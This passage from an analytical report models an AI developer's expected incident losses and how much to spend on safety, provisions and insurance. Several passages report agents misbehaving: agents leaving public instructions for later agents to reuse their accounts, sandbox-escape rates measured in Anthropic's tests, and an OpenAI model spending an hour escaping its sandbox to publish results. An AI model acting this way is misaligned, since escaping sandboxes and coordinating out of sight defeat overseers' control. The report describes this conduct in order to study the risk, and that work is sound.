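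Incidents may not be independent, either. All four of Anthropic's incidents arose from one company's environments. In AISI's tests, an agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. When one fault can cause several incidents, the number of incidents varies more from year to year than the Poisson formula predicts.

The developer also needs to check that the 1% chance is for next year, with its 8 million runs. If someone estimated it from last year's activity and the danger grows in proportion to use, the chance for next year is about 4%, and the severe event alone adds $800 million to the estimated loss.

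If the severe event really has a 1% chance of happening each year, losses should be near $240 million in the 99 years out of 100 when it doesn't happen, and more than $20 billion in the year when it does.

Suppose the developer had no incidents last year. Multiplying a rate of zero by next year's runs gives an expected loss of zero, which is far too confident. If the true chance of an incident is p per run, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n clean runs rule out only rates above 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 2 million clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per million, which would mean an expected 12 incidents and $120 million in losses next year.

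By the same rule, the developer would need about 300 years without a severe event to rule out a yearly chance of 1% or more.

### Borrowing other developers' experience

A developer with a short record could also learn from other developers' losses. Actuaries, who estimate losses for insurers, do this with a method called credibility weighting:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × outside rate, where Z = n/(n + k)

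In this formula, n is the developer's own exposure, and k is the exposure at which its own record gets half the weight. An actuary finds k by dividing the random variation in a single firm's record by the variation in true rates between firms. The more firms' true rates differ, the smaller k is, and the more each firm should rely on its own record rather than the outside rate.

Suppose developers with comparable systems average 5 incidents per million runs, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 1.3. For Poisson counts, the random variance per million runs equals the average rate, so k is 5 divided by 1.3², or about 3 million runs. The hypothetical developer has 2 million runs, which gives a Z of 0.4. Its estimate becomes 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5, or 4.2 incidents per million runs, and the expected cost of next year's ordinary incidents rises from $240 million to $336 million. After a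 year without incidents, its estimate would be 3 per million, only 40% below the average for comparable developers.

Credibility weighting works well when many firms report similar events in similar ways, which AI developers don't yet do. A pool that included Anthropic's 141,006 runs and AISI's 122 would produce an average that described neither set. It would also contain no catastrophe, because no developer has had one, so the line for the severe event would not change.

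A developer without good outside data can use expert judgement instead. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from what experts believe and revise it as evidence comes in. Under common assumptions, the credibility formula is a simple case of these methods. The paper also warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure. If they do, the estimate will jump after every such failure and will be little steadier than one based on the developer's own incidents.

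### When last year's rate no longer applies

The credibility formula gives a developer's own record more weight with every run. This makes sense only if old runs are informative about next year's systems, which is often not true for AI.

Anterola and colleagues collect results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Two models released in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, each failed all ten attempts. In April, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A developer relying on its records up to February would have had no complete intrusions to count.

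Rates can also fall from one model to the next. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 4.7 did something severely harmful in 22% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 39%, Mythos 5 in 82% and Opus 5 in 31%. Extrapolating from the first three would have led to an estimate of at least 82% for Opus 5.

Suppose half of the invented developer's runs next year use a new model that causes incidents at three times the old rate. The average rate doubles to 6 per million, and ordinary incidents cost $480 million. The Poisson interval includes that figure only by chance, because it does not allow for a new model. If last year's exposure had been a hundred times larger, the interval would have been very narrow, but the estimate would have been just as wrong.

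Records of past incidents also omit the largest potential losses. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* lists a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on whether AI could enable a catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid. An attack on that scale would leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. An average of past attacks could therefore be accurate and still greatly understate the loss from such an attack.

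### Testing the new model

Past incidents are a poor guide to a new model, so a developer might test the model itself. Capability evaluations, such as the 32-step attack, measure what a system can do before customers can misuse it. Their main weakness is small samples. For 2 successes in 10 attempts, Anterola and colleagues give an exact confidence interval of 3% to 56% for the success rate. They list the February models' chance of success as below 5%, but that is too confident, because ten failures in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

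A score also depends on how much computing power the tester allows. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) improved results on the simulated attack by as much as 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A criminal who uses more tokens may therefore do better than the test suggests. Even a precise score gives only the chance that an attack succeeds, so the developer still has to estimate how many people will try and how much damage each successful attack will do.

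Tests built from past incidents better reflect what goes wrong in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and misbehaved in ways OpenAI's existing tests had missed. In one case it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so it could post its results publicly. OpenAI turned such failures into new tests and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in real use. This is good evidence that the tests measure real risks, although OpenAI was judging its own work.

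Anthropic used 150 runs for its recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, which gives a margin of error of about six to eight percentage points. Mythos 5 was clearly worse than Opus 5, but the gap between Opus 5 and the newer Mythos 5.1 (33%) could easily be chance.

The percentages are of little use for forecasting because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often customers create similar conditions. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, its output had described at least part of the situation as fake, which was correct because the situation was simulated.

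Comparisons between models are more promising. Opus 5's rate was 38% of Mythos 5's, so a developer whose incidents all resembled this one might cut its estimated rate by about 62% after switching from Mythos 5 to Opus 5. But the reduction depends on the test. In another set of Anthropic's tests, which measured attempts to escape a sandbox, Opus 5's rate was 15%, about a quarter of Mythos 5's 59%. The older Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, at 70%. In a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 attacked at all, so that test can't be used to estimate a reduction.

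This kind of test is also limited because developers can build it only after a first incident. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It now has such a test, but the next incident may well have a different cause.

### Expert estimates and quantitative risk models

For losses that have no precedent, the developer has to rely on judgement, and a model can at least show what the judgement consists of. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, each for a different kind of cyberattack. Every model multiplies four quantities:

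yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each quantity for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. They calculated an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step it requires. Then they estimated how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI that could solve security problems of a given difficulty. They gave each estimate a range, and a simulation drew repeatedly from those ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

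Late-2025 AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, partly because of how the estimates were made. Most came from a language model playing various experts, and in those two models it often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the ones for a world without AI. This removed the highest losses from the distribution and lowered the average. Overconfidence about the worst case can therefore considerably reduce an estimate of expected loss.

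Human experts worked on only one of the nine, an attack on small and medium-sized firms in which the attackers lock the firms' data and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower, and the two groups' figures for the total increase in risk sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more. One human expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value.

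Getting enough experts to take part is a common problem. In an earlier exercise of the same kind, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), seven of the twenty invited experts answered every question.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They argue for publishing them anyway because other experts can then see exactly which number they disagree with, which is impossible with a risk rating of "high". That is a good argument for building a model, even if its output is given very little weight for now.

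Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula to compare ways of releasing a model. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and scale the result by how widely the developer gives access. On their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under full public access to keep the extra expected harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that full public access would cause roughly $67 billion a year in extra expected harm.

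That figure is proportional to the estimate for all cybercrime, so it ranges from about $13 billion to $133 billion across that estimate's 90% interval. The low end is still far above $1 billion, so the finding about public access would hold even if the cybercrime estimate were far off. It is much less certain whether restricted access is acceptable, because that depends on how well the restrictions work, and the researchers chose those inputs themselves.

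A developer can't copy a figure like this $67 billion into its own estimate of losses, because the figure covers harm to everyone from criminals' use of AI. A court might make the developer pay for all, some or none of its share of that harm. The figure is closer to what a government would want to know.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates a tail loss, the damage from worms that destroy data. Worms are programs that spread from computer to computer without human help. John Halstead and Luca Righetti draw on past worms, a risk model and a pilot survey. They conclude that if frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the rare kind of exploit that such worms need, the extra damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. The expected loss also depends on how likely that condition is. If the damage would be $5 billion a year,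 the expected loss is $500 million a year at a 10% chance and $50 million at 1%.

The estimate for the invented developer's severe event is just as sensitive. A yearly chance of 0.2% would add $40 million to its expected loss and a chance of 5% would add $1 billion, so the total could range from $280 million to $1.24 billion, even without uncertainty about ordinary incidents. None of the models from 2025 and 2026 narrows that range much. The developer would do better to plan with the whole range than to defend a single estimate of 1%.

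For some dangers, researchers have declined to give a number. Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons, found too little evidence, and instead listed the evidence that an estimate would need. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that estimates of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, lack relevant historical data. Declining to give a figure is honest in a research paper, but if a developer leaves that line blank in a spreadsheet, the total is the same as if the danger didn't exist.

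## Deciding how much to spend on prevention

A developer that expects to lose $440 million next year can use that figure to set its safety budget. It should keep adding money as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss, and stop when it prevents exactly one, rather than simply budget $440 million. Economists call this a marginal rule because it depends on the return from the next dollar, not the average return.

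Suppose the first $10 million a developer spends on prevention averts $200 million of expected loss, and the next $10 million averts only $5 million. The full $20 million averts $205 million, but the developer would be $5 million better off spending only the first $10 million. To decide where to stop, it needs to know how quickly expected losses fall as spending rises.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

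The best-known model for deciding how much to spend on prevention comes from computer security. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) describes a company protecting a set of information. If attackers get in, the company loses L. The chance of a breach under current conditions is v, so the expected loss is vL. Spending an extra amount z lowers that chance to S(z, v).

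*On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) formally sets out the model's few assumptions about S. If the company spends nothing, the chance of a breach stays at v. If that chance is already zero, it stays at zero whatever the company spends. Otherwise, each extra dollar lowers the chance, but by less than the dollar before it. With enough money, the company can bring the chance as close to zero as it likes, but never to zero.

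Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions that fit these assumptions. One of them is:

S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β

Here α and β describe how effective the spending is. The algebra is easiest when β = 1. The company then wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending:

total cost = vL/(αz + 1) + z

The next dollar prevents αvL/(αz + 1)² dollars of expected loss. Under the marginal rule, the company stops when this equals one, so αz + 1 = √(αvL), and the best amount to spend is:

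z* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

If αvL is one or less, even the first dollar prevents no more than a dollar of loss, so the company should spend nothing extra. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) explains this result for systems with low vulnerability, which are already secure enough that more protection isn't worth its cost.

### What the hypothetical developer should spend

Suppose α is 0.05 per $ million for the hypothetical developer. Its first $20 million of extra spending would halve its expected loss, and another $40 million would halve it again. The table compares three estimates of the loss the developer is trying to prevent. The last estimate includes harm to other people and is ten times the developer's own expected loss by assumption.

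| Losses counted | Expected loss | Best extra spending | Loss that remains | Spending as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's incidents only | $60 million | $15 million | $35 million | 24% |
| The developer's expected loss for next year | $440 million | $74 million | $94 million | 17% |
| The same, with harm to others | $4,400 million | $277 million | $297 million | 6% |

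If the developer bases its budget on last year's incidents and its true expected loss is $440 million, it will spend $15 million and still face $254 million in expected losses. Spending and losses would total about $269 million, roughly $100 million more than with the $74 million budget.

These amounts are on top of what the developer already spends. *Investing in Cybersecurity* defines v as the chance of a breach under current conditions, including existing safeguards. The $440 million also depends on the rate of incidents per run staying the same while the number of runs quadruples. If the developer has to hire more reviewers to keep that rate steady, the cost of those reviewers is added to the $74 million.

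The calculation also pools all losses and assumes that spending reduces them evenly. A monitor that stops agents from deleting customers' files may do nothing about the $20 billion event, so a developer should calculate spending separately for each kind of loss. If ordinary incidents and the severe event needed separate safeguards, each with an α of 0.05, the developer should spend $49 million on the first and $43 million on the second.

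### How the answer depends on α

Nobody has measured α for AI safety, and the best budget is sensitive to it.

| α per $ million | Spending that halves the loss | Best spending, $60 million loss | Best spending, $440 million loss | Best spending, $4,400 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $500 million | $0 | $0 | $983 million |
| 0.01 | $100 million | $0 | $110 million | $563 million |
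| 0.05 | $20 million | $15 million | $74 million | $277 million |
| 0.5 | $2 million | $9 million | $28 million | $92 million |

Safety budgets should be largest when spending is moderately effective at reducing risk. A developer can stop early if a little money removes most of the risk, and should spend nothing if money barely reduces it. Someone who thinks safety research is nearly useless and someone who thinks it is very cheap could therefore agree on a small budget, at least when they count only the developer's own losses. When harm to others is included, an α of 0.002 leads to the largest budget in the table.

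To estimate α, a developer would need to know how much a safeguard reduced incidents and what it cost. If a classifier cost $10 million and cut expected losses by a third, α would be 0.05. The comparisons between Claude models in Anthropic's recreated attack provide something like a measure of the reduction for one kind of incident, but they don't include costs. A developer could fill this gap fairly easily by recording the cost of each new safeguard alongside its results.

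### The 37% bound

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both of their families of functions, the best investment never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. When β = 1, the ceiling is exactly 25%, and it rises toward 37% as β grows. The invented developer's budget therefore never exceeds a quarter of its expected loss, whatever the value of α.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the bound to controls on AI agents and concludes that a programme costing more than a third of the expected harm is "over-insuring". This is too strict, because the bound depends on the shape of S. Suppose a developer could eliminate a $60 million expected loss by isolating its research network for $50 million, but partial isolation would do nothing. The developer should pay for full isolation, even though it costs 83% of the expected loss.

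Willemson found counterexamples that stay much closer to the original model. In one limiting case, a threat has an expected loss of $100 million, and spending $z million on prevention reduces the risk to (1 − z/100)² of its original level, so $100 million would eliminate it. The best choice is to spend $50 million, which removes three quarters of the risk. Willemson showed that examples satisfying all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions can get arbitrarily close to this 50% of expected loss. Dropping a technical condition about the smoothness of the risk curve allows examples close to 100%.

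Later work clarified when the bound does hold. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits a 2012 paper by Baryshnikov with a general proof. According to *SECAdvisor* (2023), the proof requires the breach function to be log-convex, which means that each extra dollar must remove no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. Willemson's functions break this condition because the last few dollars eliminate the threat. Some AI safeguards probably work the same way, such as deleting a dangerous capability or disconnecting a system from the internet, while better monitoring probably has ordinary diminishing returns.

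The best amount to spend also depends on whether attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the model and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. This version of the model fits criminals who look for ways around a developer's filters better than it fits accidents.

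Gordon and Loeb's curve, and therefore the 37% rule, also assumes that the company gets the most protection it can for its money. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that finding the best measures for a given budget is itself a hard problem. The model also covers a single period with fixed conditions, but attacks often come in bursts, which *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) tries to account for. A budget above 37% of expected loss therefore gives an AI developer reason to check its estimates, but doesn't prove that it is wasting money.

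### Why developers spend less than society would want

The invented developer's budget is $74 million or $277 million, depending on whose losses it counts. *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) describes L as the loss to the firm itself. If an agent breaks into a hospital, the developer may pay for the investigation and a settlement, but it doesn't bear all the losses of patients whose operations are delayed. A developer that follows the marginal rule perfectly will therefore still spend too little from the public's point of view.

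Gordon and several colleagues later extended the model to include harm to outsiders. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, this raises the best investment by at most 37% of the expected outside harm. In the invented example, it raises spending by $203 million, only about 5% of the $3.96 billion of harm to others. This is somewhat reassuring for a regulator, because fairly modest additional spending could prevent most of the outside harm if α is anywhere near 0.05.

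Courts can make developers pay for harm to others, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that legal liability would create badly needed incentives to invest in safety. But a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose the invented developer has assets of $5 billion. A $20 billion event would bankrupt it and leave $15 billion of the harm uncompensated. A 1% chance of that event therefore costs its shareholders an expected $50 million instead of $200 million, which lowers the developer's total expected loss from $440 million to $290 million and its best budget from $74 million to $56 million.

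Poorer developers have less incentive to prevent their worst accidents because they can't pay damages beyond what they own. A company with Anthropic's $131 billion in cash could survive a $20 billion claim, so for losses of that size this limit matters mainly for smaller developers. Incentives weaken for every developer when the harm runs to trillions of dollars or when nobody would survive to sue.

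Competition distorts the decision too, particularly when safety requires delay. Suppose a month's delay would prevent $60 million of expected losses and cost a developer $100 million in profit, of which rivals would pick up $80 million. Society gives up roughly $20 million to save $60 million, so the delay is worthwhile. The developer sees a cost of $100 million and goes ahead with the release. (If the rival is less careful, some of the benefit disappears, because customers who switch take their risk with them.)

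thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own and believes it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. But The Indian Express reports that Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus that it had already delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. The company announced the six-week delay in November. Developers can apparently delay for weeks despite competition, but there is little evidence that one would accept a year-long delay.

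### Fixed shares of the research budget

Since developers can't estimate their losses well and have reasons to underestimate them, some researchers prefer to set safety spending as a simple percentage of the research budget. The most prominent proposal, from Bengio and colleagues, has 25 signatories, including several leading AI scientists. They want large technology firms and public research funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

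The proposal includes work on keeping AI systems honest and under control, reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and helping society resist misuse. Bengio and colleagues justify the amount by the size of the stakes and describe it as comparable to spending on capabilities. They don't derive it from an estimate of losses or of what the money would achieve.

Current spending appears to be far lower. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety in a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Based on Tom's Hardware's minimum estimate of what Anthropic spent on research and internal computing in the first half of 2026, 6% would be about $360 million and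 a third about $2 billion. The comparison is rough because the 6% comes from one week and the proposal concerns whole research budgets.

A fixed share has practical advantages. Outsiders can check it if the company's accounts are good enough. The amount rises automatically when the company spends more on building powerful systems, and managers can't reduce it by assuming that next year will be safe. They can still relabel capability work as safety, and they have a much stronger reason to do so if the rule requires a third of the budget than if it requires 5%.

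The main weakness is that research spending may have little to do with risk. A company that spends heavily on a weather-forecasting model would owe a third of its budget, while one that copies a dangerous open model and sells it to millions might owe almost nothing.

Working backwards from a fixed share gives the expected loss that would justify it. Suppose the invented developer spends $600 million a year on research, including $20 million on safety. The one-third rule would require $180 million more for safety. With an α of 0.05, the marginal rule recommends that amount when the expected loss is $2 billion. This is more than four times the developer's own expected loss but less than half the figure that includes harm to others. The one-third rule would therefore make the developer spend more than is best for its shareholders but less than is best for the public, although a different α would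 change both conclusions.

Setting a constant share also ignores timing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety during an 18-month period of rapid progress. In the starting scenario, safety gets 5% of compute throughout and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Raising safety's share to a constant 14.8%, at customers' expense, lowers the chance to 58%. Giving safety 25.8% early on and 5% later takes no more service from customers but lowers the chance to 52%, because early discoveries offer protection for longer.

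Gan also considers whether the compute for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service immediately, whereas taking it from research delays better models. At the main service budget Gan considers, taking it from research does less harm whenever research uses more than 64% of compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal work, so research's true share could be below 64%. The scenario's probabilities are assumptions, not forecasts.

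### Jones's model of existential risk

The losses so far have been payable in dollars. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the marginal rule to human extinction. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical person who divides income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. The person chooses x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

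The first term is the benefit of consumption now. V is the value of the rest of the person's life, β discounts it because it comes later, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction. Spending lowers that chance:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−kx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of that risk, and k measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. The person should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to them as the extra chance of survival that dollar could buy.

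Jones assumes that there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, which is roughly 180 times yearly consumption per person. With these inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

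| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

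As with α, the best budget can be smaller when spending is more effective. The best share to spend is lower if spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk than if it would eliminate 50%.

The result is less robust than the table suggests. Every row is above 5%, but the table changes one assumption at a time, and a larger change to a single assumption can bring the best amount to zero, as it does if the risk is 0.1%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the main inputs at random, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs the best amount was at least 1%. In 33% it was zero, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

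The model strongly supports the claim that large spending could be reasonable, even under ordinary moral views. It is a much weaker guide to the exact amount, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give a figure. The least certain input is how much risk the money would remove. No one has ever spent a year's GDP on a research problem, so there is no precedent on which to base an estimate.

### Limits on how fast safety work can grow

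One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's entire computing and infrastructure bill was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. One objection to Jones's figures, and to a lesser extent the one-third proposal, is that safety work couldn't use that much money. There are few experienced researchers, and a developer that tripled its safety team in a year would spend much of that year recruiting and training.

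More money may not solve some safety problems. Bengio and colleagues concede that several need breakthroughs, and that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time. But they argue that researchers have done comparatively little on many of these problems, so more work may well bring progress. This is a good reason to expect the first extra dollars to help, but it doesn't show that spending a third of the research budget would.

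In the invented example, a limit on budget growth costs the public much more than it costs the developer. Suppose the developer can use only $40 million well next year. The best budget for the developer alone is $74 million, and the limit raises its combined spending and losses by $19 million. If the developer also counts harm to others, the best budget is $277 million, and the limit raises the combined total by about $930 million.

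This arithmetic can be useful even when its inputs are uncertain, because with β = 1 the best budget changes much less than the expected loss does. Raising the yearly chance of the severe event from 0.2% to 5% increases the developer's expected loss from $280 million to $1.24 billion, but the best budget rises only from $55 million to $137 million. Both budgets are well above the $15 million that last year's incidents would justify.

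Uncertainty about how well safety research works may also matter less than it seems. Gan tested constant splits of compute that a regulator must choose before knowing how productive safety research will be. When safety work didn't also make models more capable, the chosen split came within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant split at the main budget. When safety work might also make models more capable, the gap reached 5.9 points. These results cover only 13 sets of assumptions and could change if safety research were much less productive. They suggest that a developer can set a budget without a precise estimate of that productivity, although expecting to learn a lot soon is a separate reason to wait.

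A developer that can't hire safety staff quickly enough can still reduce its risk by running its agents less. The invented developer could run them 4 million times next year instead of 8 million. If the chance of the severe event is also proportional to use, its expected loss would halve to $220 million before it hired anyone. But it would give up the profit from the other 4 million runs, so it would probably choose to grow more than the public would like.

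## Setting money aside and insuring against losses

Even if the hypothetical developer spends the best amount on prevention, it expects to lose $94 million next year, and a severe event could cost it $20 billion. Five sources of money can pay for such losses: provisions in its accounts, insurance, a captive (an insurance company that the developer owns), shareholders' capital and public money.

Provisions, insurance and capital differ mainly in when the money has to be available. A developer records a provision only after something has gone wrong, but it has to buy insurance beforehand, from an insurer willing to sell it. Capital can pay for almost anything, but the developer may have spent it on chips by the time a claim arrives.

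### Why provisions come after incidents

The US accounting rules for uncertain losses, ASC 450, sort losses by likelihood. A company must deduct a loss from its profit if it has probably already incurred the loss by the date of the accounts and can reasonably estimate the amount. If the loss is only reasonably possible, or the company can't reasonably estimate it, the company describes it in the notes instead. The rules forbid provisions for general business risks, and being uninsured doesn't count as a loss.

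Anthropic's recorded liabilities, for example, include money it owes from a copyright dispute it settled, but little or nothing for the ones it might lose. The company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had used to train its models. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* (2026), it paid $300 million in 2025 and carried the other $1.2 billion as a liability at the end of June 2026. Music publishers, Canadian authors and news publishers are also suing, but those cases are at earlier stages and Anthropic has not put a total on them.

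The invented developer expects to lose $440 million next year if it adds no prevention, but its provision for them is zero because none of the incidents has happened yet. It can record only the unpaid part of last year's $60 million. Even after an incident, the provision may be too small. If a lawsuit will probably cost between $100 million and $2 billion, and no figure in that range is a better estimate than the others, the developer records $100 million.

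These rules are justified because without them managers could make provisions for whatever might go wrong, hiding profits in good years and releasing them in bad ones, and investors would struggle to tell how the business was doing. But the rules also mean that a company's accounts show more evidence of preparation after an incident, however careful the company has been.

A developer that wants to set money aside for a future incident has to hold it as capital or in a designated fund. US rules let a company earmark part of its retained profits, as long as it keeps them within shareholders' equity and still charges any losses to profit when they occur. The earmark is weak because the board can normally cancel it. Putting the money in a trust or a captive insurer (one owned by the company it insures) makes it harder to spend on something else.

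### Anthropic's cash and its commitments

Anthropic held roughly $131 billion at the end of June 2026 and has added a good deal since. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that its November listing and the private share sales alongside it came to more than $107 billion, although nearly $2 billion of that was for shares the founders sold. If its other spending and income since June had cancelled out, the company would have about $237 billion.

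On paper, Anthropic could pay for the invented developer's severe event with about 8% of that. But it has promised much of the money to its suppliers. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $114.5 billion on Google's chips by 2033, according to IT Masters Mag (2026). The Hindustan Times reports that an agreement with SpaceXAI could cost up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. These three commitments alone could total $345 billion.

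Anthropic doesn't have to pay all of this from savings. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and thezvi puts its operating cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion. If revenue keeps growing, the commitments may be manageable.

A serious incident could also reduce revenue just as claims arrived, because customers might leave or a government might order the company to withdraw a model. Anthropic would still owe Amazon the full amount, because that agreement applies "regardless of actual usage". Borrowing would probably cost more too, and thezvi notes that the company's bonds are already rated one notch below investment grade. A developer should therefore work out how much money it would have after an incident, since its ordinary balance could be far higher.

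### How much insurance developers have

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, still used that figure. That amount equals a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement and 1.5% of the cost of the invented developer's severe event.

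OpenAI considered using investors' money to insure itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. At the time it had raised roughly $60 billion. It also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, as Microsoft, Meta and Google have done for risks such as hacking, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*.

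A captive has its own accounts and an insurance regulator, so the parent company can't freely take the money back to buy chips. The captive can also pass some of the risk on to reinsurers, which insure insurers. But it is still, as CSIS puts it, "a balance sheet partition". If a developer moves $360 million from its bank account into a captive and buys no reinsurance, the group has the same amount of money to pay for losses as before.

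In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also said that its existing policies may not cover claims from misuse of its models, from the models' own behaviour or from their use in high-risk settings. It may also be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", as quoted in the National Law Review. Companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, as a finance professor told CBS News, so these warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic expects a disaster. However, insurers and brokers agree with Anthropic about the limits of insurance.

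George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, and that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in talking up demand for his product, but the head of the brokerage Marsh Risk also said there was too little insurance capacity for every kind of risk the AI boom was creating, although he thought this was changing.

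### Why insurers offer so little

Insurers rely on having many customers whose losses are mostly independent. If an insurer has 10,000 such customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year, it expects 100 claims a year and will almost never have more than 130, so it needs only a modest amount of capital beyond its premiums. If all 10,000 use the same AI model, and the 1% is instead the chance that a fault in the model harms every one of them, the average is still 100 claims a year, but most years have none and about one year in 100 has 10,000.

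An Aon executive said the insurance industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 connected claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). This suggests that developers might eventually be able to buy several hundred million dollars of cover for isolated accidents, while cover for widespread failures stays scarce. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across different types of policy, so an insurer might not notice how much it could owe for a single fault.

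The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, tested generative AI against standard insurability criteria. It found that the main problems were the maximum possible loss, the large average loss, and insurers' limited knowledge of the system compared with their customers'. Losses also vary too much for an insurer with only a few cases to calculate a meaningful average. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars when its chatbot misinformed a passenger, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over its training data.

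Even when losses are small, insurers face a problem because they do not know as well as the developer does how carefully it monitors its agents. Careless developers will be the keenest to buy cover. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, careful developers may decide it is a bad deal and leave, so the average customer becomes riskier and the premium has to rise.

### Exclusions and new policies

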